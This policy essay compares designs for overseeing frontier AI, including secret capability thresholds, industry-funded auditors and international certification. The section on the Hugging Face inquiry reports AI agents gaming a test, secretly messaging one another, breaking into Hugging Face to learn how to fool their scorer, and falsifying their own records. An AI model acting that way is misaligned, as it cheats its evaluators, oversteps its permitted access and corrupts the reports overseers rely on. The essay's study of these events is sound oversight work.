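De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the method secret, as the government has done with encryption. In the 1990s American companies could export products with 40-bit encryption keys fairly freely but needed permission for most stronger ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every value takes about 65,000 times as long for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit key. Any engineer could check a product's key length to see whether the rule applied, and the NSA never had to reveal how fast it could break a key. However, foreign buyers could guess from the limit that the NSA was able to read messages protected by 40-bit keys.

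AI ability has no exact unit like the bits that measure an encryption key's length. An engineer can read that length from the design, but nobody knows how well a model can hack until someone tests it, and further training can change its ability. Computing power is easy to count but predicts danger poorly, as De Mooy acknowledges. If the government published the full test, developers could train their models to do badly on it.

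School examinations are a more realistic model, because an examining board publishes the syllabus and the pass mark but keeps the questions secret. The NSA could similarly announce that it will review any model that can break into a defended company network without human help in more than a stated share of attempts. It could publish some practice tests and keep the real ones secret. In most cases, the real tests would not need to be classified. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it withholds from developers, ExecutiveGov reported.

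De Mooy would also publish yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. A developer would get written reasons with only the real secrets removed, and could appeal to a different authority. American courts have required something similar. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to give up wind farms it had bought near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but that the government could withhold the rest. A developer could argue for the same treatment if an order took its model off the market. It would have a weaker claim if it had limited the model "voluntarily", as OpenAI did.

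The government has a strong case for keeping individual findings secret, because a report that explained exactly how a model broke into hospital equipment would help attackers. Its case is weak for the definition of a covered model, which Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the June order does not provide. Publishing that definition would let every developer know whether it had to prepare for a review, and would give foreign spies little information.

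### Sharing intelligence across borders

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the early Cold War through the Five Eyes alliance. The heads of their cyber agencies issued a joint call to action in June 2026, which the NSA published. Such partners usually need the originator's consent before passing on a secret. Britain could therefore use an American tip to test a model, but could not give the tip's details to an international agency unless Washington agreed.

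The rule works among five countries that have trusted one another for decades. An agency with 40 or 100 members would be much harder to run on the same terms, because each member would worry about where its secrets might end up. Even unclassified data can create a risk when many governments hold it. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, warns that a register of the commercial models used to build military tools could help an enemy who gained access to it. Rivals share least of all, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 depends on what each government chooses to pass on.

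An international body can still use secret intelligence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found in the early 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed. The agency's board then confirmed that the agency could act on information from member states. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion, but samples taken by the agency's inspectors pointed to several. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store nuclear waste.

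In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, showed the board the photographs in a closed session, and the board called on North Korea to open both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council. So the agency could receive intelligence, check it against its own evidence and persuade other governments, but it could not force North Korea to open the sites.

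The International Atomic Energy Agency also had to rely on what a few states chose to show it. A government may withhold whatever doesn't suit its policy, or share something false. In 2003 the agency found that the United States had given it forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. It could detect the forgery because it had its own specialists and no stake in the American case for war.

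An AI agency would find it harder to check the intelligence it received. In North Korea, the inspectors could compare plutonium samples with the government's declaration. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre and its power supply, but they reveal nothing about the model inside. To verify a claim that a foreign laboratory had trained a dangerous hacking model, an agency would need to test the model itself, and only the laboratory or its government could give it access.

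## What private standards and audit bodies can take over

Much of frontier AI oversight needs no classified intelligence, and private bodies already do similar work in other industries. One writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers, and another does the same for power companies. Several of the 2026 plans for AI copy their design. Both bodies rely on government power at almost every step, so an AI body that copied their design without that power would be much weaker.

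### How FINRA and NERC work

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the companies that run the high-voltage power grid, and in the United States it answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Both are private non-profit corporations funded by the industries they oversee.

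NERC's standards were originally voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and a joint government inquiry found that power companies had broken several of the standards. It recommended making them compulsory, which Congress did in 2005.

Government power matters most in deciding who has to follow a private body's rules. Federal law bars nearly all brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to FINRA. Grid companies don't have to join NERC, but the 2005 law requires them to follow NERC's standards. Without such laws, a company could escape a strict rule by leaving the body that set it.

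FINRA's staff draft rules with advice from committees of brokers, and its board approves them. The SEC then publishes each rule for comment and has up to 240 days to accept or reject it. NERC has traditionally put draft standards to an industry ballot, where they need two-thirds of a weighted vote, before FERC approves them or sends them back. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative, as Thomas explains. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

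FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years. They can demand documents and testimony from members and their staff. If someone refuses, FINRA can bar them from the industry. FINRA can't compel a bank or a customer outside its membership to cooperate, but the SEC can subpoena their records.

If a firm disputes a violation, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry hear the case. They can fine, suspend or expel the firm. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines, but a firm that wants to stay in business has to pay, because FINRA can expel it for not paying and federal law bars expelled firms from the industry.

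A firm can appeal a FINRA decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. NERC must send each penalty to FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until at least the 31st day afterwards, which gives FERC time to intervene. An AI body with NERC's timetable would avoid the late review that the Fifth Circuit objected to in the horse-racing law.

### Five designs for AI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, modelled partly on FINRA and NERC. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, proposes a standards body that would test models itself. A few days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing an unpublished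 plan for a regulator under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Thomas's SRO is the most detailed of these designs.

The fifth design relies on several competing private bodies instead of one. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, describes a version in which a government defines the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify them. Freedman runs Fathom, the group that promoted the idea in California.

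| Design | Funding | Board | Who tests | Who can block a release | What stays with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Developers, with yearly outside audits of their procedures; later, outside auditors | Not specified; developers attest that they followed their own frameworks | Supervision and a final veto; early access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
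| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Oversight; a share of national security testing |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | Not disclosed | Unclear | Not disclosed | Some form of SEC supervision |
| Thomas's SRO | Levy on computing providers | Independent majority, plus elected industry members | The SRO's staff | The SRO, if a model fails its tests; the agency can suspend a model already in use | The membership threshold; approval of rules and budget; appeals; rules for open-weight models |
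| Licensed IVOs | Developers' fees | Each IVO has its own | Competing IVOs | Nobody, unless a government makes verification a condition of sale | Required outcomes; liability; granting and revoking licences |

The designs differ on who decides which models the rules cover. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks that define a "Frontier-class" model, and would exempt every model below them. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and have either NIST or the FARO replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would leave the decision to the supervising agency, which better protects smaller competitors.

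FINRA's power rests on compulsory membership, which Hassabis's plan would at first lack. Developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the review would become mandatory once it had proved effective. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting this way but wanted a clear route to mandatory rules. NERC's standards became compulsory only after a disaster, which supports Bengio's position.

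Proposals also differ on what an audit should examine. Google's first audits would be "procedural", checking whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. A developer that promised 50 hacking tests and ran all 50 would pass, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model. Google would move to audits against common technical standards once these exist. Fathom wants verifiers to examine the product as well. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by an author from Fathom, compares this to an independent crash test.

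Google would also limit what auditors see and publish. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, such as the summaries that developers publish with their models. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, and the auditor would submit it to the FARO in confidence. These limits would keep trade secrets and security flaws confidential, but an auditor limited to those documents is unlikely to discover a problem that the developer left out of them.

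Hadfield and Freedman reserve three functions for government: setting minimum requirements that apply to everyone, making the liability rules and licensing the verifiers. They argue that a trade-off between innovation and danger is a choice of values, which a private body has no authority to make for the public. However, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes verification as voluntary for developers. A careless developer could stay out unless the government also set minimum requirements.

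When several independent verification organizations (IVOs) compete, a government can close a bad one without stopping all verification, but developers can shop for a lenient one. A single self-regulatory organization (SRO) prevents that shopping, but if it performs badly, no substitute is ready to take over.

Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes could also coordinate a slowdown in development. This would need a different kind of government permission, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exemption for safety coordination. In the meantime, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would protect them from antitrust liability.

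### Speed, pay and expertise

Hassabis would update the tests roughly every quarter, at least initially. An approval process like the SEC's can take eight months, so if an agency had to approve every change, some tests would be out of date before anyone could use them. The agency could instead approve the types of attack to test for and the pass mark, and let the private body change individual tests.

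Industry bodies can be slow, however. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states. Federal and NERC investigators recommended that plants prepare better for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later another winter storm caused long blackouts in Texas, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Mandatory cold-weather standards for power plants took effect only in April 2023. The industry had the technical knowledge to act in 2011, but stricter rules would have cost its members money.

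Thomas expects the same reluctance from an AI body, which would have good reason to write one adequate set of rules and stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Developers would then have a reason to act first. This would work only if the agency had enough skilled staff to write a usable rule, so a private body cannot fully replace expertise in government.

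Pay is a stronger argument for private bodies. At the $1 million salary Thomas assumes, a body with a $200 million budget could hire 100 engineers and spend the other half on computing and administration. CAISI has a far smaller budget and has also struggled to keep a leader. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. A private body could hire people like Burns more easily, though it would still have to decide whether they should examine their former employers.

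Auditing frontier models takes some of the same skills as building them, but an auditor can find a serious flaw in a model without being able to train one, as the Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards reportedly did. This weakens the argument in *The Inspector*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, that independent auditing is impossible because it takes the same skill as building the models. The overlap does mean that auditors will often come from the companies they inspect and may hope to return to them.

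Thomas would use some of these connections by having developers appoint safety officers licensed by the SRO. The officers would sign off on tests and could take concerns directly to the SRO's board. An officer who approved a false result could lose the licence, and one fired for refusing would still have a credential that other developers recognised. Thomas also expects developers to press for strict examination of their rivals. That is plausible when a rule costs one company more than another, but all of them might prefer weak enforcement of a rule that is expensive for everyone.

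Thomas admits that Congress could also let a public regulator charge the industry fees and skip some rulemaking steps. He favours a self-regulatory organization (SRO) because Congress has repeatedly created private bodies with these features but has never given all of them to a public regulator. His case therefore depends on a prediction about Congress rather than on anything that only a private body can do.

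### The White House Accord

The private oversight that the United States has actually adopted is looser than any SRO. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, whose formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

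1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

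The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense. The Accord does not create a common auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its auditor, and two auditors could use different tests on similar models.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's task force agreed on a timetable. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review their compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA reported. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*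 (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding".

Suppose a company still has no auditor on 1 January. The Accord contains no penalty, and nobody can expel the company from the market. The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC might take action over a broken public promise. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their decisions. If it won a first case, the usual result would be an order to stop the deception, with fines if the company broke it. A case over a missed committee meeting would be weaker, because the company promised only to aim for the date.

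A company that hired an undemanding auditor would be even harder to challenge. Cato, which welcomes the Accord's flexibility, asks who would decide whether controls are "robust" and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from prosecution. It also asks whether officials might punish a signatory with export controls, as they did Anthropic in June. The Accord leaves these questions open, so it gives the public little assurance of enforcement and companies little protection from arbitrary punishment. If a new developer never signed, the FTC has no promise to enforce, although a court might eventually treat the Accord's practices as the ordinary standard of care.

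### Who chooses the auditor

The conflict of interest that AI Frontiers sees in licensed verifiers also affects the Accord's auditors, because developers choose and pay both. An invented example shows how strong it could be. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss to the auditor is

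0.4 × 5 × $10 million = $20 million.

If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $200 million, the expected loss is

0.05 × $200 million = $10 million.

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer it audits would make more money by being lenient, because the developer could dismiss it for a harsh report. Frontier AI auditors would be especially vulnerable because there are only a handful of developers, so losing one as a client might cost an auditor a fifth of its income. If an agency assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, developers could not dismiss them for harsh reports, and auditors would make more money by being honest.

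Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and could switch agencies if they expected a low rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Government rules had increased demand for ratings by letting financial firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a buyer could benefit from a high rating even if it was wrong.

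A certificate for an AI model could have a similar effect if it gave the developer an advantage in court. According to Hadfield and Freedman, a bill in Ohio would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had submitted to verification by a licensed IVO. They argue that a government could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. The SEC has had a similar power over rating agencies since 2006, but the three largest agencies kept their registrations through the crisis. Markets depended on them, and several developers might depend on one verifier in the same way.

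Assigning auditors to companies worked better than letting companies choose them in one careful test. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment suggests that private auditors can be honest when their income does not depend on pleasing the company, although measuring smoke is simpler than evaluating a frontier model, and far more people can do it.

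The United States uses a weaker remedy for company accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Companies still choose their auditors, but the SEC appoints the board. Google cites the board as one precedent for its FARO, which would oversee AI audits in a similar way but would have developers' representatives on its board.

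#### Board seats and funding

On the board of Thomas's SRO, independent members would have two or three more seats than industry. Developers would elect their representatives jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Companies would probably respect a board chosen this way, but the industry members could also keep out a well-qualified critic.

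An independent majority on the board is not enough to ensure strict oversight. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, yet Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it, and that a former FINRA enforcement chief complained that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA did not label a single brokerage "restricted" in the first year that it could, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms on securities disputes, but FINRA's failure to use the label even once is hard to dismiss.

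Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. If providers sold $200 billion of AI computing a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise the $200 million in the earlier example. Congress would set the minimum and maximum rates, so developers could not threaten to cut the body's budget after an unwelcome decision. Some of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, but a compulsory levy would give them no more control over the body than taxpayers have over a government agency.

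#### Khan's case for public enforcement

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, thinks letting AI companies regulate themselves would be a mistake, however carefully they designed the system. She compares their proposals with Meta's attempts to govern itself from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to hold off government intervention while the company hid evidence of harm to children. Hadfield and Freedman share part of this concern, warning that voluntary self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules.

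Khan argues that prosecutors and regulators don't need to wait for a new institution. Product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and she wants enforcers to hold executives personally responsible for break-ins by their companies' systems. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

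Her argument is strong against voluntary promises such as the Accord but less decisive against an SRO, which Congress would create and an agency could overrule. Khan also writes that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests and that judges are lenient with companies. If so, public enforcement would have to improve before it could do what she asks. State prosecutors are a partial solution because the president does not control them.

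Public agencies also delegate, sometimes more than their defenders acknowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers by pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly, but a government can keep the legal power to refuse approval without knowing enough about what it is approving.

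### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The inquiry that followed is the best available test of what private investigators can do after an AI incident, because public prosecutors also made demands over the same events.

#### What the investigators received and found

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software through a particular flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

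OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days there and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

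The agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for downloading software, and about 1,200 did. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without completing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they organised a search for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

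OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal answers, according to The Decoder. The outside investigators found that stealing answers was not the main motive, so hiding the answers better might not be enough to fix the problem. They also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained an altered command or result, although all the alterations the investigators saw were small. They found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people rather than the scorer.

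#### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could examine. They had planned a two-day visit, but after their first reports noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Google's proposal for fixed sets of documents might have forced an auditor to stop at the first set. The investigators could not run the internal model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the attack. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warned that the agents were often unreliable.

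OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote no more than 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. The investigators stated that the remaining redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

The inquiry did not cover several of the most serious questions, including how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the break-in extended, and how well OpenAI carried out its own investigation and repairs (Greenblatt, 2026). The Accord will require auditors to assess a company's safeguards. Because this inquiry did not assess them, it does not show whether auditors will get the access they need.

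Most of what the public knows about those subjects comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June and that staff had let the test continue. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these embarrassing facts, but METR and Redwood did not verify them.

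The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR faced this pressure even though it took no fee, so changing who pays an auditor will not remove the pressure if the company still controls access.

#### What public authorities could compel

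A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking it to preserve its records. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, said they had also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely. OpenAI could refuse these requests unless a state obtained a court order.

Later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena ordering OpenAI to appear and produce records. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena relies on a state law against deceptive business practices and contains 16 requests. Two cover other incidents, including any unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model into any computer. Alabama could set the period itself and ask a court to enforce it, instead of having to accept OpenAI's choice as METR and Redwood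 did.

The state also demanded details of every employee involved in training the model and the names of people who had raised concerns beforehand, and set a deadline of 14 September, according to Gizmodo (2026). Investigators need to know who warned the company and what managers did about it. But employees may be less willing to put concerns in writing if they expect prosecutors to get their names, so the whistleblower protection the states requested is important to their own investigation.

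Only a public authority can question an unwilling company's executives under oath, force the company to hand over records, or demand evidence from other businesses that the agents entered. But those powers alone would not help a state consumer protection office understand 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The technical work took specialists, expensive computing, and repeated discussions with OpenAI's staff.

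Outside specialists also need supervision. In August METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen an access key from a researcher's personal system and used it to run an AI company's models. METR found no further damage and tightened its rules. The theft was minor compared with the break-in at Hugging Face, but Nguyen and colleagues expect a central evaluator to attract spies. Such an evaluator would need much stronger security than a small non-profit normally has, and someone with authority to inspect it.

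The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A legislature could make this compulsory by creating an AI board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and invites manufacturers' engineers to help interpret it, but its own members decide what caused the crash. An AI board could likewise hire METR's researchers for their technical skill and use its legal powers to get them the records. OpenAI would still explain its systems, but it would not choose the dates or the questions.

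## What international bodies can take over

An American AI board with subpoena powers could make OpenAI hand over its records, but it could not force a developer in Hangzhou to do the same, even if that developer's AI agents broke into an American hospital. People can use a model from almost anywhere, and the harm can also occur anywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national rules may therefore fail to protect people even inside the country that makes them.

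A country that regulates alone may also lose companies to a more lenient one. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the problem as a game with three steps. A government restricts something technology companies do. The companies comply or look for a way around the rule, and the government then tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a determined company could run its models in another country instead of complying.

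A country's rules on selling AI models apply to every company that wants customers there, so a country with a large market loses little by imposing them. Rules on training are easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. International agreement would therefore add most to rules on training and data centres.

Governments still have reasons to keep control. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and finds that a central body has more political weight and avoids duplicated work, but risks being slow and brittle. Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. Meanwhile, many governments are paying for their own data centres and models, and ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) reports a common fear that this will make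 coordination harder.

The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave other governments another reason for self-reliance, since it cut off allies as well as rivals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that allied defenders need the same abilities that justify restricting a model, such as finding software flaws without human help. Few governments would show their developers' methods to an organisation that employs their rivals' citizens, and international organisations have no police to enforce their decisions.

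### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification as a way around both problems. An international organisation would certify that a country's oversight of civilian AI meets common standards, and the country would regulate its own companies.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National governments enforce the standards. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO's standards.

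Before Brazil could get a certificate for AI, the organisation would write minimum standards with help from national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The computing threshold is a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, and it would have covered DeepSeek's V3.

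Brazil's congress would then put the standards into law, in whatever form it preferred. A Brazilian regulator would license developers, check the tests on their models and punish violations. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

The organisation would audit the Brazilian government next. It would compare Brazil's law with the standards and judge whether the regulator could enforce them in practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, already audits governments this way, checking a country's laws and assessing whether they achieve 11 defined outcomes.

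If Brazil passed, its developers could sell to other certified countries. If it failed, those countries would ban products that depend on Brazilian AI and could refuse to sell Brazil advanced chips. Each country would do this under its own trade law.

The international organisation would write standards and inspect governments, and states would keep control of legislation, licences, penalties, liability and borders. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

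#### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

National regulators would examine developers' methods, so the organisation's staff would not need to see most of them. But if a developer discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, the organisation would need to lower its threshold. Explaining why could help rival developers and hostile governments make the same discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the developer's government could recommend a lower threshold without giving the reason, but they accept that other countries would find this less convincing.

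#### Would countries join?

The threat of losing trade is supposed to persuade them. Suppose a country's developers earn $10 billion a year abroad and weak rules save them $2 billion a year. These numbers are invented. If certified countries buy a share *s* of the exports, staying outside costs more than it saves when

*s* × $10 billion > $2 billion, or *s* > 20 per cent.

A group that bought half of a country's exports would persuade it to join, but a group that bought only a tenth would not. Trager and colleagues propose adding to this pressure by denying certification to any country that has not adopted the trade restrictions. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule they would need it to avoid punishing one. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a major market left.

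The calculation holds only if members would stop buying. They could probably do without a small supplier, but banning American models would hurt their own hospitals and banks, and most members also depend on American chips. Certification would therefore put the least pressure on the United States, where the leading developers are. China could also resist, because its developers have a large home market.

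Members would also struggle to find the banned AI. A customs officer inspecting a medical device cannot tell which model wrote its software. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

### Which functions to move

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions might perform, from safety research to monitoring compliance, and then group them into four possible institutions.

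| Institution | What it would do | Existing bodies like it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Political pressure; limited research |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, FATF, International Atomic Energy Agency | Persuading countries to join; keeping standards up to date |
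| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI, perhaps by developing it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Spreading technology that people could misuse |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to models; taking researchers away from developers |

The United Nations has begun some of the commission's work. In August 2025 its General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Governments still have to decide what to do about any danger the panel describes.

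Ho and colleagues put four of their functions under "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but none consists of fining a developer, blocking a release or compensating a victim. The closest is monitoring, which could include issuing certificates or licences, and the paper treats even this as a future possibility. Researchers who favour international institutions therefore leave most coercion to states.

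*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines when the benefits of international cooperation outweigh its drawbacks. It scores nine policy areas on four factors: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can avoid regulation by moving to countries with laxer rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together.

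The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations involved in the research, reports strong benefits from internationalising five areas: oversight of companies that supply computing power, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (recording where a piece of text or an image came from). It reports lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction, and would leave these four areas to national governments or internationalise them less.

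By sharing its model evaluations, one laboratory can warn 50 governments about the same model, including those that could never afford to run the test. But bias depends more on local languages, groups and laws, so a bias test result from Canada may be of little use in Nigeria.

#### Chips as the incentive

Chips are the hardest case because the whole system proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) depends on them. The paper proposes four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs in advance and eventually approve releases. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier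 models together in a public-private partnership.

Belfield's strongest argument is that very few companies make this equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment on the main international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He acknowledges his main assumption, that frontier models will continue to need enormous amounts of computing power. His plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

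The United States has little reason to put its chip controls under an international agreement. It now uses them as it likes, including to bargain with China, whereas Belfield's agreement would bind it to common rules about who may buy. Growing sales of Huawei's chips would also weaken the threat of cutting off supply. Dennis and colleagues' doubts about internationalising chip distribution therefore look better founded for now, though the agreement would become more plausible if several countries could supply advanced chips and feared one another's sales.

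#### Domestic rules first

Trager and Belfield both build their systems on national regulators, and the United States does not yet have one for frontier AI. Dean Ball's complaint that American developers could not tell what they had to prove supports settling domestic rules first, because an international organisation cannot compare a country's oversight with a common standard until that oversight exists. A premature agreement might also commit many countries to poor tests.

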